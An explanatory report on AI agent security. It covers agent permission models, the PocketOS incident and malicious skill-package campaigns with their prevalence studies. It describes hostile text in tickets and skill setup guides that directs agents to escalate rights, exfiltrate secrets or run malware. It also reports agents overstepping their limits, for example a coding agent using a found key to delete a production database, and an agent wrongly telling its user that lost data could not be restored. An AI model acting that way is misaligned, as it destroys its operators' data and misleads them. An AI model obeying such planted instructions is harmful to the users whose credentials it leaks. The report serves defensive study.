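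Suppose Ana and Ben are employees who can each read and edit only their own help desk tickets. Priya, an administrator, can read and edit every ticket and assign roles. The agent's own identity can read and edit every ticket but can't assign roles. The rules give these results:

| What happens | Requesting user's rights | Agent's own rights | Shared rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya asks for a summary of Ana's ticket | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
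| Priya's agent reads Ana's ticket, and hostile text in it asks for Ben's ticket | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Hostile text in Ana's ticket asks the agent to make Ana an administrator | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Ana starts the agent and asks for Ben's ticket | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Priya asks whether Ana and Ben have reported the same fault | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

Giving the agent **the requesting user's rights** is easy to understand and stops Ana from using the agent to read Ben's ticket directly. However, hostile text can trigger any action the requester is allowed to take. This is worst for administrators, whose agents may read tickets from the whole company. The rule also prevents an agent from doing work that its user can't do, even if the company would like it to.

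Giving the agent its own identity allows such work, and a company can keep the agent's rights narrow even if its user has broad ones. But the agent may then do things for users that they aren't allowed to do themselves. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who can't open the personnel database but asks an agent for everyone's salary. If the agent has access and answers, it is a confused deputy. In the notation above, reading the salaries is in *R*(*g*) but not in *R*(*u*).

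That problem can spread when agents call each other. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that each agent's access list applies to the identity of the component directly before it. If an employee starts an agent that runs as an AI user, and that agent calls a second one, the second agent's access list applies to the AI user, not the employee. A company that gives the first agent elevated rights should check which other agents those rights let it call.

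**Shared rights** are the only option of the three that stops the attack in the second row, but they also block Priya's reasonable question in the last row. The agent has to read both tickets to compare them, and once it has read Ana's, it loses the right to read Ben's. Starting with Ben's ticket doesn't help, because Ben can't read Ana's. As with the NCSC's rule, an email from a stranger may leave the agent with no rights at all.

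*Conflux* has further rules for consent and delegation, which might let Priya approve the comparison deliberately. The paper proves that its basic rule confines an agent to the shared rights, provided the system accurately records whose text influenced each request. Its runs on AgentDojo, a set of tests for attacks on agents, covered only actions that read data, so they don't test how well the design handles changes to records.

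### Recording whose text mattered

Keeping that record is difficult. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a standard vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium for recording how something came about. The vocabulary can record whom a program acted for and, separately, what material the program used. In the first ServiceNow case, a record showing only whom each program acted for would lead from the record agent back to the administrator. It would omit the low-privileged user, because they supplied text and delegated no authority.

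*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes making every step's authority cryptographically traceable to a human's grant of rights, and lists the confused deputy among the threats this addresses. Such a record would help an investigator and expose an agent that acted without a grant. It would be less useful in this case because the administrator had started the ticket agent, so the copying of the private ticket would trace back to a valid grant.

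Records are harder to falsify if every component signs what it adds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that companies can't always enforce this when they combine different systems. An unsigned step may leave out an author, and the shared-rights rule would then allow too much.

Companies can combine the first two answers without such a record. The agent may then do only what both it and its user may do, which is *R*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*g*). ServiceNow's role filtering, which it has also called role masking, works similarly. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, the agent gets the roles that are both held by the user and on an approved list. In the example, this combination stops Ana from becoming an administrator or asking for Ben's ticket, and still lets Priya compare the two tickets. It doesn't stop the hostile text from making the agent get Ben's ticket.

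For a company help desk, the combined rule seems the best starting point because it blocks little ordinary work. The shared-rights rule refuses more requests, but this is justified when an agent is about to copy one person's data to another or change someone's access, since those were the harmful actions in Costello's first tests. All of these rules depend on correct authentication. In the second ServiceNow case, even the shared-rights rule would have treated the outsider as the administrator and allowed the new account.

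### Standards work in 2026

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for views on a possible project about agent identity in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The draft proposes a demonstration with commercially available technology, leading to a practical guide for companies, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

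NIST's *Back to the Future* gives a clearer indication of the agency's thinking. In it, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and rights, all tied to the user or system operating it. This is closest to the combined rule. They advise against giving an agent a user's password or letting it work through the user's own account, because the company then can't reliably tell whether the user or the agent took an action.

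Fisher and Galluzzo also point to Transaction Tokens, a draft specification for carrying information about rights along a chain of people and agents. It is meant to reduce those rights as one agent delegates to another. That could help where an agent passes work to a more powerful one, as in the first ServiceNow case, but the reduction would depend on who delegated the work. They don't propose reducing rights according to who wrote the text an agent has read.

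Guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners also recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with tightly limited rights, according to Enterprise Security Tech.

NIST has not yet settled what its project will produce. The NCCoE is still seeking comments on the project's scope and on whether a demonstration is the best approach, according to the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page uses "SI" (for "Super Intelligence") where the draft had "AI".

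## The PocketOS deletion: destructive action without an attacker

Rules about whose rights an agent should use assume that the agent uses only rights it was given. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software, used a key it had found in a file to delete the company's production database. The deletion took a single request and involved no attacker.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a company called Railway hosted the database. The two main accounts are *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, a Railway employee. They agree on what happened but disagree about how far Railway's design was to blame.

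### From a login problem to a deleted database

1. The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details it was using.
3. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is Railway's term for the storage that holds a service's data.
4. It looked for a key that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains.
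5. It sent the deletion request to Railway's API, the interface that other programs use. Railway accepted the key and deleted the volume, which held the production data, without asking anyone to confirm.
6. The backups that Railway kept in the same volume disappeared too.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

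Railway did recover the data, and Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*) that the recovery took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in contact. Crane also says 30 minutes, but that can't be counted from the first message, because Crane had written to Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion.

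Some other reports get basic facts wrong. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says the agent found an AWS key, but Crane and Railway both say it was a Railway key. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) says Anthropic operates Cursor, but Cursor is a separate company's product that can run Anthropic's models. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports "significant data loss", which was how things looked before the recovery.

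### Four failures and who could have prevented them

| What failed | What happened | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's decision | It deleted a volume instead of asking the developer | Cursor, Anthropic and PocketOS, though none of them could guarantee it |
| The key's reach | A key meant for web domains could delete storage | Railway, and PocketOS when it created the key |
| The irreversible call | Railway deleted the volume at once | Railway |
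| The backups | The same request removed the customer's access to them | Railway, or PocketOS by keeping recent copies elsewhere |

PocketOS had tried to prevent the first failure with written safety rules. One rule that the agent later quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The rule didn't strictly cover deleting a Railway volume, which isn't a git command, but a human developer would probably have seen that the same caution applied. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

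Cursor also advertised guardrails against actions that could destroy production environments. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it is unclear whether a person had a chance to stop the request. Several days later, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

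Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in agents used by its own staff. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. The article distinguishes "overeager behavior", in which an agent goes beyond what the user would approve, from "honest mistakes", such as assuming a shared resource was only for testing. The PocketOS agent's use of the domain key was overeager. The agent may also have mistaken the production volume for a staging one, but the evidence for that comes mostly from what it wrote afterwards.

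### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane presents this as a written confession, and several headlines called it an apology.

The model wrote its confession after the deletion, in answer to a question that made clear something had gone wrong. Its rules and the record of its actions gave it enough to write a plausible explanation, whether or not that explanation was true. Another model shown the same record could have written much the same confession without having deleted anything. Unless the program had kept the model's earlier reasoning, the model had no separate record of why it had acted.

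Anthropic's automated permission check, described below, ignores the agent's own messages because an agent could produce "persuasive rationalizations" for a dangerous action.

An earlier case shows that an agent's account can be wrong even about simple facts. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the agent said it had panicked. The user, Jason Lemkin, could not test that claim. Galileo, which sells guardrails for AI, reports in *Production Guardrails for AI* that the agent also told Lemkin the data could not be restored. He tried to restore it anyway and succeeded.

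Researchers could also test parts of the PocketOS confession. A full log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation and what it had read about the volume before deleting it. Crane published the deletion request and the confession, but not the log. Researchers could also investigate what caused the decision by running the same situation many times and changing one detail, such as the wording of the safety rule.

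### Found keys and their limits

Crane says every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Railway disputes this, and each side is partly right. Railway's *Public API* lists account, workspace and project tokens. An account token works across everything its owner can access, while a project token works in only one environment of one project. PocketOS had an account token. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

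A project token for staging should not have been able to access production. But a company needs a production key to manage the domains of its live service. Railway's list includes no token limited to particular operations, apart from the permissions a user can grant to an outside app through OAuth, a standard way of authorising apps. A production key created for managing domains might therefore also be able to delete production storage. Preventing this requires limiting the key by operation as well as by environment, much as a restricted database account limits what a query can do.

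In August 2026 a Railway customer, dimau, asked for a read-only key to give to an agent in the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. According to the accepted answer, Railway had none. The answer suggested using Railway's MCP server and instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, but written instructions had already failed at PocketOS.

That month, another hosting company, Qovery (2026), introduced keys with permissions that customers set for each action. It explained that a key allowed to modify an environment can often delete it too.

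Limiting the agent's own key is not enough if other keys are lying around. As before, *R*(*g*) is what the agent's own identity allows. Let *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on be the keys in files it can read. If nothing stops the agent from using those keys, its rights are in effect

*R*(*g*) ∪ *R*(*k*₁) ∪ *R*(*k*₂) ∪ …

One forgotten account token can therefore let an agent bypass the limits on everything else. A hostile skill package could steal the same token. Companies can reduce the risk by removing tokens from project files, making them expire quickly, and running the agent in a sandbox that can't read the rest of the machine.

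Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived keys, leaves none on disk and lets the user choose which projects to open. Abdelwahab also says an agent can't go rogue there because the server offers only predefined tools. That claim is too strong, because an agent could still misuse one of those tools or find an old key in a file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths when a user denies a permission request.

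### Delayed deletion

Before the incident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but not one made through its API. Railway had built this safeguard into the website rather than the deletion operation, so it didn't protect customers whose agents used the API.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), from 1 May, announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. Railway schedules each requested deletion and emails the owner a link to cancel it. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, the company's support bot replied that nobody can shorten the window. This is inconvenient for customers who want a volume deleted immediately, but it also means that an agent can't persuade anyone to waive the delay.

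Unlike a confirmation prompt, a delay lets automated scripts keep working without waiting for a person. It can also cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, saw that a deleted volume was still listed, assumed the deletion had failed and kept retrying. An agent could make the same mistake and then look for a more drastic method. To avoid this, the API could reply that it has scheduled the deletion and give the time.

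Forty-eight hours may also be too short. A deletion on a Friday afternoon becomes final on Sunday afternoon, before many companies are back at work. Crane noticed within minutes because customers depended on the database, but it might take a company weeks to notice a deleted archive.

The delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume, so it doesn't protect against an agent that logs in to the database and deletes every row. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed its data. Backups restored only part of it.

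### Backups under separate rights

Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and argues that a copy stored with the original is not really a backup. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the website, and that Railway also keeps its own off-site copies in case of disasters. Those copies are a safeguard, but PocketOS could not restore them itself and had to wait for Railway. Railway now delays the deletion of customers' backups as well.

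A backup protects against a mistaken agent only if no key within the agent's reach can delete both the data and the backup. In the notation above, the combined set of rights must not include deleting the backup. Storing the backup in another building doesn't meet this condition if the same account controls both copies.

In November 2026, law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. He recovered the files only because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026).

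The backup also needs to be recent. PocketOS's three-month-old copy let it reopen, but without the last three months of bookings. A nightly copy under a separate account would have limited the loss to about a day of bookings.

### Confirmation the agent cannot give

Crane wants services to require confirmation for destructive operations in a form that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or replying to a text message or email. Typing the name can stop a person who has clicked on the wrong volume, but an agent can supply the name as easily as it sent the request. A text message works better, provided the agent has no access to the phone or its messages.

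The person also needs to know what they are approving. They learn very little from a request that identifies the volume only by a long ID. Railway could use its own records to show them that the volume holds PocketOS's live database, that its backups would also be deleted, and when the deletion would become final. It could then accept the approval for that deletion only. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of extra approval for risky actions, concludes that approval protects only against the effects the person is asked about.

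In that study's tests, agents completed all 97 ordinary tasks with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. This suggests that such a system need not interrupt people constantly. The approvers were simulated, so the tests don't show whether real people would read the prompts.

### How carefully people approve

Many agents already ask for approval before they run a command. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them.

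In an experiment described in the same article, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many.

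Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second model checks actions instead of the user. Its published totals give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 937 commands, or 89%. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have raised this only to 943, or 89.6%. A person who is used to clicking "approve" therefore adds almost nothing to the automated check, and about one dangerous command in ten gets past both.

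The experiment supports a product decision that Anthropic announced in the same article. People would probably do better at work, because the testers weren't using their own code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared.

Auto mode also did somewhat worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 overeager actions from Anthropic employees' sessions in an earlier test by the company. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

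Academic studies also find problems with approval prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do. Some reports involved both problems.

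People consider some decisions more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Plans are easier to judge than technical commands, and users see fewer of them. This is a good reason to ask for confirmation only when an action is hard to undo, and to describe the consequences in plain language. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. Some users will still approve the wrong action, so important deletions should also be reversible.

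### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

PocketOS is one of many published cases. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which an AI system harmed a company's production systems without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, including the kinds of control it recommends, so it benefits if companies see this as a large problem.

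Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. These came from incident databases, including the OECD's, and from research, the security press and online forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. They judged 344 relevant to businesses, including the 188.

Deletion was the most common kind of real-world damage, accounting for 65 of 137 incidents in the report's text. A chart in the same report shows 69, and its figures for financial harm and hidden corruption also differ from the text. In an earlier version of the report, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that some recent PocketOS data was permanently lost, which Railway and Crane contradict.

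The collection is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, and it supports limiting deletion first. It can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody counted the tasks that agents completed safely. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that dramatic public cases are overrepresented and that failures that leave no trace are probably undercounted.

They also found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. Agents may have become more dangerous, but companies were also using far more of them, and journalists and users may have become more likely to report failures. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents carried out in each period and what share of the failures became public.

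## Malicious skills in public marketplaces and how common they are

The PocketOS agent's deletion of a database was unintended, but malicious skill packages are published to do harm. Their publishers can reach many machines at once, and a package's scripts usually run with the rights of whoever installs it. According to Li and colleagues, the major community marketplaces don't require a security review before publication.

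### A GIF maker that ran ransomware

In *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*, Cherny (2025), a researcher at the network security company Cato Networks, showed that a small change can make a useful package dangerous. Cherny added one short function to the script in a package that Anthropic had published for making animated GIFs. The function looked like a finishing step for the image, but it downloaded and ran a second script. In a closed test environment, this launched MedusaLocker, a real ransomware program, which encrypted the machine's files. Criminals use ransomware to demand payment for unlocking a victim's files.

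Even in Claude's strictest security mode, the user saw only the package's main script, which looked safe. The second script wasn't in the package, so neither the user nor Claude could read it beforehand. Claude did review the code it could see, according to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025).

Cherny reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October 2025 and published it on 2 December. Anthropic answered that skills are supposed to run code, that users see a warning first, and that users are responsible for running only skills they trust. Cherny agreed that skills have to run code, but objected that a single approval also covered downloads, file changes and network connections the user never saw. Cherny called this a consent gap, a term later surveys also use.

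Anthropic's answer is common for software and reasonable for users who can judge a publisher, but it helps less against a slightly altered copy of a package from a publisher they already trust. The test couldn't show whether people would install such a package. Cherny's warning of a multimillion-dollar loss relies on IBM's average cost for a ransomware incident, not on the test's results.

### ClawHavoc, January and February 2026

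Within two months, attackers were publishing malicious packages in bulk, targeting OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent (formerly Clawdbot, then Moltbot) that became very popular in early 2026. People connect it to their email, calendars and chats, and add skill packages from a marketplace called ClawHub. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy.

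Antiy dates the first malicious package to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from one account. The next day, the security company Koi published an audit of all 2,857 packages then on ClawHub and named the campaign ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw bot narrates Koi's *ClawHavoc: 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

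The packages attracted users by offering things many people wanted. In Koi's audit, 111 posed as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube tools. Another 29 had names that users might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software. Antiy found that some came with 500 to 700 lines of documentation, probably written with AI, which made them look professional.

Most of the packages came with instructions to install a helper program first, and that program was the malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious packages for testing detectors, reports that 607 of 703 packages (86.3%) used a false requirement of this kind.

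The hostile text therefore often worked by deceiving a person instead of a model. A user who followed the instructions ran the malware with their own permissions, so no check on the agent's action requests could have stopped it. If the agent did the setup itself, it was the confused deputy.

On Apple computers the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents, SSH keys (which log in to other machines) and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. On Windows the malware could record keystrokes. A few packages worked differently. One, a weather tool, also sent its author the file where OpenClaw keeps its keys for paid AI services.

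Neither Koi nor Antiy says how many people lost data or money.

### Reconciling 341, 824 and 1,184

Reports on ClawHavoc give three totals, which come from two companies and cover different sets of packages:

| Malicious packages | Counter | Date in 2026 | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 packages then on ClawHub, with 335 of the 341 from one campaign |
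| 1,184 | Antiy | 5 February | ClawHub's historical repository, including packages it had already removed |
| 824 | Koi | 16 February | Koi's continued scanning, as ClawHub grew to over 10,700 packages |

The removed packages probably explain much of the jump from 341 to 1,184 in four days. Two accounts supplied 1,067 of Antiy's 1,184, or about 90%. Koi's later total may be lower than Antiy's because ClawHub had removed many packages before Koi could scan them, but Koi doesn't say whether this is the reason.

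The two companies may also have counted new versions of a package differently. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, scanned 3,984 packages that had appeared on ClawHub by 3 February and found a critical problem in 534, less than half of Antiy's count of malicious packages two days later. They counted each package once, however many versions it had. If Antiy counted each version separately, that could explain part of the difference.

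Some later descriptions are misleading. Li and colleagues write that the campaign "compromised" at least 1,184 packages, which could suggest that the attackers took over other people's work, but the attackers uploaded their own packages. Antiy's total covers every malicious package it found on ClawHub, so some may not belong to the campaign. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Cisco that the campaign's 800 or more packages made up roughly 20% of the marketplace, but 800 is under 8% of Koi's 10,700.

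### The Paperclip copies, July 2026

In the summer of 2026, an attacker used copies of real packages to build an audience on skills.sh, a marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel. The main account is Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. Zenity sells security products for agents.

Paperclip is a popular AI tool that comes with its own skill packages. On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation with almost the same name and copied Paperclip's public code into it. By 5 July the copied packages were on skills.sh, where they began to collect installations while they were still harmless. The attacker added malicious instructions on 11 July. That day the packages reached number eight on the marketplace's trending list.

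The main instruction files still described ordinary tasks, but a separate setup guide contained instructions for the agent to download and run a malicious program. The program searched more than 100 places where developers keep SSH keys, cloud credentials, database logins and similar secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker. Because agents load packages in stages, an agent would open the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

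The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The malicious packages on skills.sh stayed up for three weeks, until Zenity noticed them late on 1 August.

### What 1.7 million installations measures

Zenity reports that the Paperclip copies had more than 1.7 million installations by 2 August. This is the sum of the counters that skills.sh displayed for every package in the family, and it differs from the number of victims in several ways:

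- A person who installed six of the packages added six to the total. Several individual counters stood near 300,000, so if people usually installed the family together, the total would represent roughly 300,000 occasions.
- The counters don't identify unique users, so someone who installed the same package again could count twice.
- They include installations from before 11 July, when the packages were harmless.
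- Installing a package didn't by itself run the malware. In most cases the agent also had to follow the setup guide or install the attacker's copy of Paperclip.

The number of victims could therefore be far lower than 1.7 million, and Zenity says it doesn't know how many there were. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that publishers can inflate download counts. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* repeats Zenity's caution that the 1.7 million figure doesn't count victims. TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, makes a claim that the figure can't support.

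### What removal left behind

Vercel and GitHub removed the Paperclip copies within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. This stopped new installations from those listings, but TechRadar points out that users still have to delete the copies on their own machines. Zenity Labs adds that the instructions may remain in other repositories and marketplaces.

ClawHub's cleanup in February missed some packages. On 5 February, Antiy found 60 malicious packages from one account still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that eight of the 76 packages they had confirmed as malicious were still available that day. Their employer, the security company Snyk, also found a new variant of a package that ClawHub had removed on 3 February. The variant already had nearly 100 installations.

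Deleting the package may not be enough either. *MalSkillBench* describes one that kept running the attacker's code in every later session, even if the user never used the package again. Zenity (2026) found another containing instructions for the agent to reinstall it if someone deleted it. Stolen keys also keep working until their owners replace them. Zenity Labs therefore advises anyone whose machine ran the malware to treat the whole machine as compromised.

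After ClawHavoc, ClawHub began to hide any package that three users had reported, and it added automatic scans. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious packages that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two stole data from Macs. Two others misused the agent to earn money for their creators, in one case by inserting affiliate links. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

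### What the 26.1% figure counts

Liu and colleagues made the first large attempt to measure how common dangerous packages are. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 packages from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. After removing duplicates, very short packages and others they couldn't use, they analysed 31,132. Their program, SkillScan, searched for 14 risky patterns and used a language model to judge the candidates. It flagged 8,126 packages, or 26.1%.

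The most common category was data exfiltration (sending data to outsiders), at 13.3% of packages. Privilege escalation followed at 11.8%, then supply chain risks at 7.4% and prompt injection at 0.7%. A package could belong to several categories.

Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" broadly. The term covers malicious code, careless code and anything that could be dangerous even if the author meant well. The severity levels show how much this matters:

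| Highest severity in the package | Packages | Share of all analysed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,619 | 5.2% | Hidden instructions |
| Medium | 2,522 | 8.1% | Use of administrator rights without a clear reason |
| Low | 3,985 | 12.8% | Reliance on other software without specifying its version |

Almost half of the flagged packages had only low-severity patterns. A developer might leave out a version number simply by copying someone else's template.

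Liu and colleagues reviewed the 87 packages they considered riskiest and found clear signs of malice in only 23. This supports a weaker conclusion than their claim that the high-severity patterns strongly suggest malicious intent. One such pattern is downloading and running an outside script. Cherny's altered GIF package did this to fetch ransomware, but a package that Liu and colleagues give as an example does it to install an ordinary developer tool, so scanning for the pattern alone can't reveal why the author used it.

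The study also leaves out 7,353 packages (17.3% of those collected) whose repositories no longer existed. Liu and colleagues think malicious packages were probably more likely to disappear, because users and platforms remove them. If so, the study underestimates how many malicious packages people had been able to install.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

SkillScan sometimes flags harmless packages and misses vulnerable ones. To measure both errors, two researchers labelled 200 packages by hand. SkillScan's precision, the share of flagged packages that really were vulnerable, was 86.7%. Its recall, the share of vulnerable packages that it flagged, was 82.5%. These figures allow a simple correction:

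1. Of the 8,126 flagged packages, 8,126 × 0.867 ≈ 7,045 should really be vulnerable.
2. These are only 82.5% of all vulnerable packages, so the full number is 7,045 ÷ 0.825 ≈ 8,540.
3. As a share of all packages analysed, that is 8,540 ÷ 31,132 ≈ 27%.

The correction is small because about 1,080 false alarms largely offset about 1,500 misses. It is valid only if the labelled sample represents the whole collection, which isn't quite true because the sample drew equally on two marketplaces of different sizes. After adjusting for this, Liu and colleagues put precision at 84.5% and recall at 83.8%, which would make the result about 26%. Their own correction, which uses a different formula, gives 26.5%, with a likely range of 23% to 30%.

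All these results are close to the original 26.1%. Detector errors of this size therefore can't explain why other studies report much lower rates.

### Packages that researchers confirmed as malicious

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked only for deliberate abuse. The study shares its first author, Yi Liu, with the earlier one and uses the same two marketplaces, from which the researchers collected 98,380 packages in January 2026. They narrowed these down in three stages:

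1. A search for suspicious patterns, partly with a language model, selected 4,287 candidates.
2. The researchers ran all 4,287 in isolated containers that held fake passwords and keys as bait. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the bait to an outside address.
3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

That is 3.7% of the packages they ran and 0.16% of those they collected. A single attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the 157.

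The true number is probably higher, because the researchers never ran the other 94,093 packages and limited each test to 60 seconds. They treat the marketplaces' removal of all 157 as independent confirmation, but a marketplace might remove a reported package as a precaution.

On ClawHub, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found a critical problem in 13.4% of packages and manually confirmed that 76 packages (1.9%) were malicious. They didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged, so 76 is a minimum. *ClawdPwned*, another audit of ClawHub, identified 49 of 2,556 packages (1.9%) as likely malicious.

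The largest count comes from the antivirus company ESET. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that ESET analysed roughly 900,000 packages and classed more than 3,000 as malicious and about 25,000 as suspicious.

Some packages endanger their users even though their developers meant no harm. In a random sample of 17,022 packages from skillsmp.com, Zhiqiang Li and co-authors (2026) found 520 that could leak passwords or keys.

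### How repository context lowers the count

A package can look suspicious mainly because a scanner checks it in isolation. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that at least one scanner flagged 19.29% of packages on skills.sh. A classifier that the researchers built on GPT-5.3 labelled 38.8% of packages malicious. The count fell when the researchers also considered each package's repository.

A package that sends data to an address a scanner doesn't recognise looks, on its own, like it is stealing the data. If the package comes from the repository of the company that runs the address, it may be a normal part of that company's product. But an attacker can fake this kind of context. The malicious Paperclip packages were in a complete copy of a real project, so someone checking them would have had to notice that the copy belonged to the wrong organisation.

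### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Packages | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | Any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| *Context Matters* | skills.sh | Flagged by at least one scanner | 19.3% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | A critical problem, according to a scanner | 13.4% |
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 | Judged malicious | 11.9% |
| Zhiqiang Li and co-authors | 17,022 | Could leak passwords or keys | 3.1% |
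| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious by hand | 1.9% |
| ESET | About 900,000 | Classed as malicious | 0.3% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious after running | 0.16% |

The rates differ mainly because the studies count different things. A missing version number is enough to put a package in the first row, while the last row includes only skills that behaved harmfully during a test and that human reviewers agreed on. The two studies by Yi Liu and colleagues used the same two marketplaces about a month apart, yet the first rate is more than 160 times the last.

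Koi's 11.9% is high even though Koi counted only malicious packages. The figure comes from one marketplace a day after attackers had uploaded hundreds of packages, so it is a poor guide to the rate in an ordinary month. Liu, Chen and colleagues collected their packages from different marketplaces in January, mostly before those uploads.

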